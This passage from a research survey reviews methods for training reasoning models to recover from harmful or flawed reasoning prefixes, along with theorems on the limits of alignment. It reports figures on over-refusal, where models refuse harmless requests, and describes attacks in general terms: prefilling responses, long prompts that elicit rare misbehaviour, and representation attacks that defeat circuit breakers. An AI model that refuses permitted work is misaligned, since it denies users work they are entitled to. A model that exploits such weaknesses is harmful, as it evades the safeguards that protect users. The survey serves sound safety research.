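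Lee and colleagues also tested a method much closer to DAgger on Qwen3-0.6B. The model in training wrote each response, and a copy of the original model, given the refusal instruction, supplied the target probabilities for every token. The average of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate was 28.9%, compared with 29.7% for ThinkSafe, but training took 37 hours instead of about three. Training on the model's current states helped little here. It might help more in tests that start from flawed reasoning, where recovery matters most.

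### How the methods compare

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. For the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model trained on STAR-1, reported over-refusal on XSTest ranges from 2.4% in the ThinkSafe paper to 42.0% in the AdvChain paper. The papers used different graders and training settings, so the last two columns below show changes measured within each paper.

| Method | Depth of the training states | Whose reasoning | Tested at greater depths? | Over-refusal | Reasoning scores |
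|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | from about 500 words into a flawed trace, and from the prompt | another model's opening, then its own | main test probably 200 words; repeated openings go deeper by an unstated amount | same or lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning | maintained or higher |
| Self-ReSET | from wherever the model first goes wrong | its own | several depths, but training may have covered them | lower in two models, 2.4 points higher in the third | maintained or higher |
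| AdvChain | whole traces, with a mistake at an unstated depth | a stronger model's | unclear, as the paper gives no depths | 1 to 2 points higher | up to 2 points lower on most tests |
| STAR-1 | whole safe traces | a larger model's | flawed openings of about 200 words, with limited recovery | usually higher | mixed |
| short or firmer safe traces | whole traces, averaging 155 to 397 tokens | other models' | no, the tests began at the prompt | about 5 to 7 points higher | 1 to 2 points lower on average |
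| ThinkSafe | whole safe traces | its own | no, the main tests began at the prompt | at most 2 points higher | from 1 point lower to 3.5 higher |

### Which tests are missing

None of these experiments clearly shows that models can recover from flawed openings much longer than those used in training. This could be tested directly by training a model on flawed openings of up to 500 tokens, then measuring recovery at 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models might extrapolate better than chat models did with ordinary responses, since they can keep thinking before they answer, but this needs measuring.

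As with ordinary responses, experiments also need to separate the effect of a mistake's position from the effect of its length. Researchers could insert the same 100-token mistake after 500 or 5,000 tokens of harmless analysis. They could also compare a model's own mistakes with another model's at the same depths, which would show what accounts for Self-ReSET's advantage.

It is also unclear whether models still recover from flawed reasoning after later training on mathematics or code, since fine-tuning on harmless data quickly weakened recovery in ordinary responses.

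Training on flawed traces could also be compared with correcting the trace while the model writes it. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes software that adds "Wait, think safely" when a monitor flags the reasoning as unsafe. On one model that handles images and text, this reduced attack success from 63.3% to 5.7%, and correcting the first one to three steps was usually enough. If such a reminder works equally well deep in a trace, developers who control the software may not need to train at every depth.

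Finally, most of these tests grade only the answer, so they miss harmful content in the trace, a problem *Chain of Risk* also describes. A safe answer also doesn't show that the model understood the danger. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that on a deliberately difficult benchmark, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered safely 98% of the time but correctly identified the risks in only 31% of its traces. Training that rewards any safe answer may leave this faulty reasoning unchanged.

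## What limits remain however much data is added?

More safety data cannot cover every possible reasoning trace, make harmful output impossible, or guarantee safety against inputs designed to defeat the model. Theorems support these limits, but their assumptions still allow a model to be safe in practice. The side effects that researchers have measured, mainly weaker reasoning and more refusals of harmless requests, depend heavily on which data developers add.

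| Limit | Basis | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| data cannot include every trace | proved, by counting | models can generalize from few examples |
| the guarantee for recovery training stops at prefixes like those in training | proved, in a simplified setting | recovery may still carry over |
| a long enough prompt can bring out rare behavior | proved, under strong assumptions | the assumptions may fail for a well-trained model |
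| tests cannot show that a failure rate is zero | proved | they can show that it is low for given inputs |
| safety training weakens reasoning | measured | data in the model's own words reduce the loss |
| safety training raises over-refusal | measured | harmless examples close to the boundary reduce it |
| a model of finite size cannot recover from every bad trace | conjectured | untested |
| refusal training makes the remaining harmful behavior easier to trigger | conjectured | evidence from only two behaviors |

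### Possible traces multiply with length

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that a model with |V| tokens in its vocabulary has about |V|^L possible outputs of length L. Most are nonsense, but the number of plausible ones is also enormous. Suppose a model has two plausible next tokens at one position in ten and only one everywhere else. An 8,000-token trace then contains 800 choices, so there are 2^800, or about 10^241, possible traces. A billion training traces would cover almost none of them, and every ten additional tokens double the total.

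The counting argument shows that training can't include every possible trace, but it doesn't rule out a safe model. Training has to teach something that carries over to new traces, and to some extent it does. About 1,280 safety recovery examples taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after most harmful openings it had never seen.

The examples missing from a dataset may be the ones that matter most. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write its own refusals to about 40,000 harmful political requests. A single attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 19.9% of them, and discarding those requests might have removed the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that share to 0.2%. Recovery data could have a similar gap if developers keep only the traces from which a model recovered.

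### Young's objective rewards recovery at every depth

A reward based only on final harm gives no useful signal once the outcome is settled. Young therefore adds a penalty for failing to recover. Let R be a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and let Q be a distribution of harmful prefixes (partial responses) chosen by the developer. Training minimizes

λ · E_{y∼P_θ}[Harm(y)] + μ · E_{y∼Q}[ Σ_t γ^{t−1} · (1 − P_θ(R | y_{<t})) ] + KL(P_θ ‖ P_base).

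The new middle term penalizes a low probability of recovery at each position t. Its strength is μ, and a discount γ below 1 makes later positions count less.

Past the harm horizon, this objective has an exact solution if training can set the prediction after each prefix separately. The solution multiplies the odds of a recovery token by e^β, where β = μγ^{t−1}. If the base model recovers with probability p₀ and the trained model with probability p, then

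log( p / (1 − p) ) = log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) + β.

For example, raising recovery from 0.0001 to 0.9 moves the log-odds from −9.2 to 2.2, so β must be 11.4. The KL divergence at that position is

0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.0001) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.9999) ≈ 8.0 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The same shift has very different effects on other starting probabilities.

| Recovery before training | Recovery after a shift of 11.4 | KL divergence, nats |
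|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |

A penalty that works after mild harmful text may do little after text that makes recovery extremely unlikely. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a shift of 11.4 at the first token shrinks to about 0.08 at depth 5,000. Without a discount, the shift stays the same at every depth, but the total divergence grows without limit as responses get longer.

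Young's guarantee sets a minimum probability of recovery for almost all prefixes drawn from Q, provided that the base model's recovery probability never falls below some positive value. The guarantee does not apply outside Q, so if Q consists of openly harmful text of up to 500 tokens, it does not cover a subtle rationalization 5,000 tokens into a trace. Importance weighting has the same limit, since it cannot correct for states that the source never contains.

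Real networks share parameters across prefixes, which could help or hurt. Recovery might carry over to prefixes outside Q, but Young suggests that a transformer of finite size may be unable to recover from every harmful prefix. The paper has no experiment on this. The objective also rewards only the next token, so a developer would need to check that the model really changes course.

### A model may not need to recover at every position

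An 8,000-token trace could need far less total divergence than the 64,000 nats implied by 8 nats per position, because the KL term in the objective averages over responses that the model generates. If one response in 1,000 reaches the harmful state, a change of 8 nats there adds 0.008 nats to the average. Young also shows that the recovery penalty is strongest, relative to the KL term, for prefixes that are common in Q but that the model rarely generates.

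Small chances of recovery add up, so a 2.3% chance at each token gives a 90% chance of recovering within 100 tokens. If the base model's chance is 0.01% at each token, raising it to 2.3% adds about 0.1 nats of KL divergence from the base model per token. Most responses recover before all 100 tokens have passed, so the expected total is only about 4 nats. That is half the divergence needed for a 90% chance at a single position.

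Such a delay matters less in the reasoning trace than in the final answer, where the user may already have received the harmful information. Young notes that stopping midway can be worse than finishing and providing context. Half a set of instructions for handling a dangerous chemical, for instance, might leave out the warnings at the end.

### Long prompts can bring out rare behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that making a behavior rare does not protect a model against every prompt. They describe the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

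P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The weight α measures how likely the ill-behaved component is before any prompt. The main theorem requires three conditions.

1. α is greater than zero.
2. The components remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence favors P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average.
3. P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt. On a scale from −1 to 1, its expected score is never above some negative value γ.

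(These β and γ are unrelated to Young's.) Under these conditions, for any ε > 0, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. The number of sentences needed is at most about

(1/β) · ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ).

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component produced the text. After n sentences typical of P₋, the odds in favor of that component are roughly α · e^{βn} when α is small. These odds grow exponentially with prompt length, so even a tiny α gives limited protection. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, an α of one in a million gives a prompt length of 3.5 sentences. Making the behavior a million times rarer raises the length only to 6.3.

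Other safeguards also lengthen the prompt needed to elicit misbehavior, but they don't make it impossible to elicit. Sampling n responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds log(n)/β to the prompt's length, or about one sentence for n = 128 in this example. A fixed safety instruction at the start adds more, in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also make misbehavior harder to elicit, since they count as evidence for P₊.

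Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not separate a real model into its components, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. Their estimates implied that about three sentences would turn the model's behavior negative, and this happened at around that length. However, the behaviors tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the experiment doesn't show that three sentences are enough to overcome a refusal to help with weapons.

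### The theorem's assumptions leave room for safer models

The third condition is the easiest to dispute. Recovery training teaches a model to switch to a refusal after harmful text. If a model does so after every prompt, no component stays harmful throughout, and the theorem no longer applies. Nobody has shown that a trained model recovers this reliably, or that current models satisfy the theorem's conditions.

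Limiting prompt length is a weaker reply. A developer could block prompts longer than the theorem requires, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, and a model that accepts whole books has room for far more than six sentences. A more useful reply for ordinary use is that the theorem proves only that a harmful prompt exists and does not estimate how often normal users would write one.

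The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists this kind of result among the theoretical limits of alignment. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) extend the argument to models with safety filters in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. If training only reweights outputs, every harmful output that was possible before remains possible. They also tested a filter that samples several responses and returns the one that looks least risky. For a small Llama 3.2 model, the harmful rate was 42% with 1 sample, 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a larger Nemotron model, the rates were 24%, 12% and 9%.

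A nonzero chance of harm in each response does not by itself explain why these rates level off. If every response independently had a 24% chance of being harmful, the chance that all 64 were harmful would be about 10^−40. The remaining failures more likely come from requests that nearly always produce harmful responses, or from responses the filter misjudges. The study also used keywords to label harm. Dutt and colleagues do not claim that alignment is impossible.

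Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that refusal training may make bad behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. In their experiments, β was about five times as large for the aligned model as for the pretrained one. If training lowered α from 10^−2 to 10^−10 but raised β from 1 to 5, the length at which the two components become equally likely, log(1/α)/β, would stay at 4.6 sentences. The evidence for this conjecture is only suggestive because it comes from the same two behaviors and the same stand-in for P₋.

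### An adversary chooses which states occur

The domain adaptation bounds described earlier compare the training distribution with a fixed target distribution, but an attacker can search for states in which the model fails. If a model fails in one state in a million, ordinary users may almost never notice, but an attacker who finds such a state can return to it every time. Safety against an attacker therefore depends on the worst loss over all the states the attacker can reach, which may stay high while the average loss falls.

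Developers can limit which states users can reach. Li and colleagues compared 32 open models, also tested commercial ones, and warn about services that let users write the start of a model's response. Removing that option blocks many deep harmful states at once, whereas training has to handle them one kind at a time. Limiting repeated attempts would also make a search harder.

The traces that safety training has to cover change even without an attacker, because training changes what the model writes. Self-ReSET addresses this by collecting new mistakes during training, but those mistakes can't reveal what an attacker will try after the model's release.

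### Safety training can weaken reasoning

The safety tax is the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* measures it on s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each, then repeated the training with traces and answers that the model had rewritten in its own words. They measured reasoning by average accuracy on four tests, and safety by the average share of safe responses on three.

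| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Safety, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.8% | 38.3% | n/a | n/a |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% | 42.3% | 98.4% |

The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to distribution shift between the safety data and the model's own writing. As they added more of the original DirectRefusal examples, the model's solutions to math problems became less like its earlier ones, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the number of examples at 600, increasing the share of rewritten examples from 0% to 100% raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

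Both trends are large, but neither isolates distribution shift as the cause. DirectRefusal has one-sentence traces, so rewriting could also have changed how much reasoning the data contained. The reported accuracies also differ between the two experiments, 16.4% and 29.0%, although both appear to use the same 600 original examples.

The tax may be avoidable. With QLoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, the rewritten DirectRefusal data raised safety to 98.7% and slightly improved reasoning, to 59.2%. The original data left average safety at only 38.3% under QLoRA, so we can learn little about rewriting from that comparison. Training on flawed traces mixed with mathematics problems also preserved mathematical ability in the experiments described earlier.

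Ten examples from STAR-1 were enough to make this model refuse, raising average safety to 98.2%, almost the same as with 1,000 examples. But the model did not learn when to refuse, and over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0% to 69.8% with ten examples and to 50.8% with 1,000.

### Most tested methods trade one error for another

Ri and colleagues tested nine safety methods on four reasoning models, using 2,500 difficult harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. Three of the methods insert safety reminders into the reasoning trace, and six use further training. The table shows some of the results, with attack success first and over-refusal second. SafePath inserts reminders, and the other three methods in the table use training.

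| Method | Qwen3-8B (%) | Phi-4-Reasoning (%) | GPT-OSS-20B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| SafePath | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |

None of the 36 combinations of method and model lowered both over-refusal and attack success. Over-refusal fell in only four, and in those four attack success rose. Training GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1 made it much less safe, perhaps because the new data interfered with its earlier safety training.

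Some of these trade-offs may still be worthwhile, depending on how often harmful and harmless requests occur and how much each kind of error matters. ThinkSafe, for example, lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 56 percentage points but raised over-refusal by 39 points. Measured over-refusal also depends on which harmless requests are tested, since ThinkSafe's own paper reported only 1.2% for this model on XSTest.

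The methods did not make the models deliberate more, either. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, all three kinds of reminder cut the number of swings between refusal and compliance in the trace by more than 60%, and swings that affected the answer also became rarer. But the study did not include RECAP or Self-ReSET, which train models to recover from flawed reasoning, so it does not show that every form of safety training has this effect.

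López-Ávila and colleagues show that the choice of training data can greatly change over-refusal. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of harmful political requests, unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. In another experiment, they added harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. On new pairs of such requests, over-refusal fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Out of 1,539 requests of each kind, the model refused about 443 fewer harmless ones and 64 fewer harmful ones. This is worthwhile for many uses, though the study covered one topic and mainly one model.

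### Testing can certify a low failure rate for given inputs

Suppose a developer samples n independent responses to one prompt and finds no failures. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion, gives an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the version that Nazeri and colleagues use is

1 − 0.025^{1/n}.

No finite number of tests can bring the upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe responses to zero. After 1,000 responses, all safe, the limit is 0.37%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million responses, all safe, or 30 billion tokens if each has an 8,000-token trace.

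A large test can also provide little evidence about deep positions. If only 10 of 1,000 traces reach depth 5,000 and all 10 end safely, the upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe endings for traces of that length is 31%. Developers therefore need to report how many traces reached each depth.

Nazeri and colleagues developed a way to prove that a failure rate is above some value. Their software explores the tree of possible responses, starting with branches that seem likely to become harmful. When a partial response is already harmful, the software adds that partial response's exact probability to a running total. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses most harmful branches.

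With a budget of only 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no failures in the reported comparisons and gave upper limits on the probability of harm between 3.8% and 28%. The tree search found lower limits of up to about one in a million. These results show that harm was possible, but not how likely it was within that wide range.

The method assumes that a response stays harmful once any part of it is. This suits a final answer that has already revealed dangerous information, but it would count a reasoning trace as a failure for considering a harmful plan, even if the plan is later rejected. Several of the experiments also used a short list of forbidden words to measure harm. The limits apply to one prompt at a time, and extending them to many prompts would require a distribution of prompts, which an attacker need not follow.

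### Methods outside these proofs have their own limits

Young's theory concerns training on a model's outputs, so it does not cover methods that train internal representations directly. The best-known example is circuit breakers, which change the activations that accompany harmful text so that the model can no longer continue the text normally. This does not depend on the model producing a refusal token, and *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) confirmed that the activations changed as intended after a harmful prefill.

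Circuit breakers still involve a tradeoff between robustness and capability. Leaving out the part of training that preserves ordinary refusals made the model more robust but less capable. A model with circuit breakers also still gives every token a positive probability. Wolf and colleagues' analysis excludes methods that steer internal representations during use, but their theorem could apply to a model with circuit breakers if a consistently harmful component survived the training.

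*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that the original tests had probably overestimated how robust circuit breakers are. Attacks that directly altered the numerical representation of the input succeeded 100% of the time. Schwinn cautions that this result may not carry over to more realistic attacks. Someone who runs an open model can alter this representation, but an ordinary user can enter only text.

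Another option is to leave the model unchanged and stop it when a separate system detects harm. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit on filters that read only the prompt. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are harmful prompts that no efficient filter of this kind can distinguish from innocent ones. The construction requires a model that shares a secret key with the attacker, which is far from the usual situation. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that read the response or the model's activations, such as the periodic checks in *Any-Depth Alignment*.
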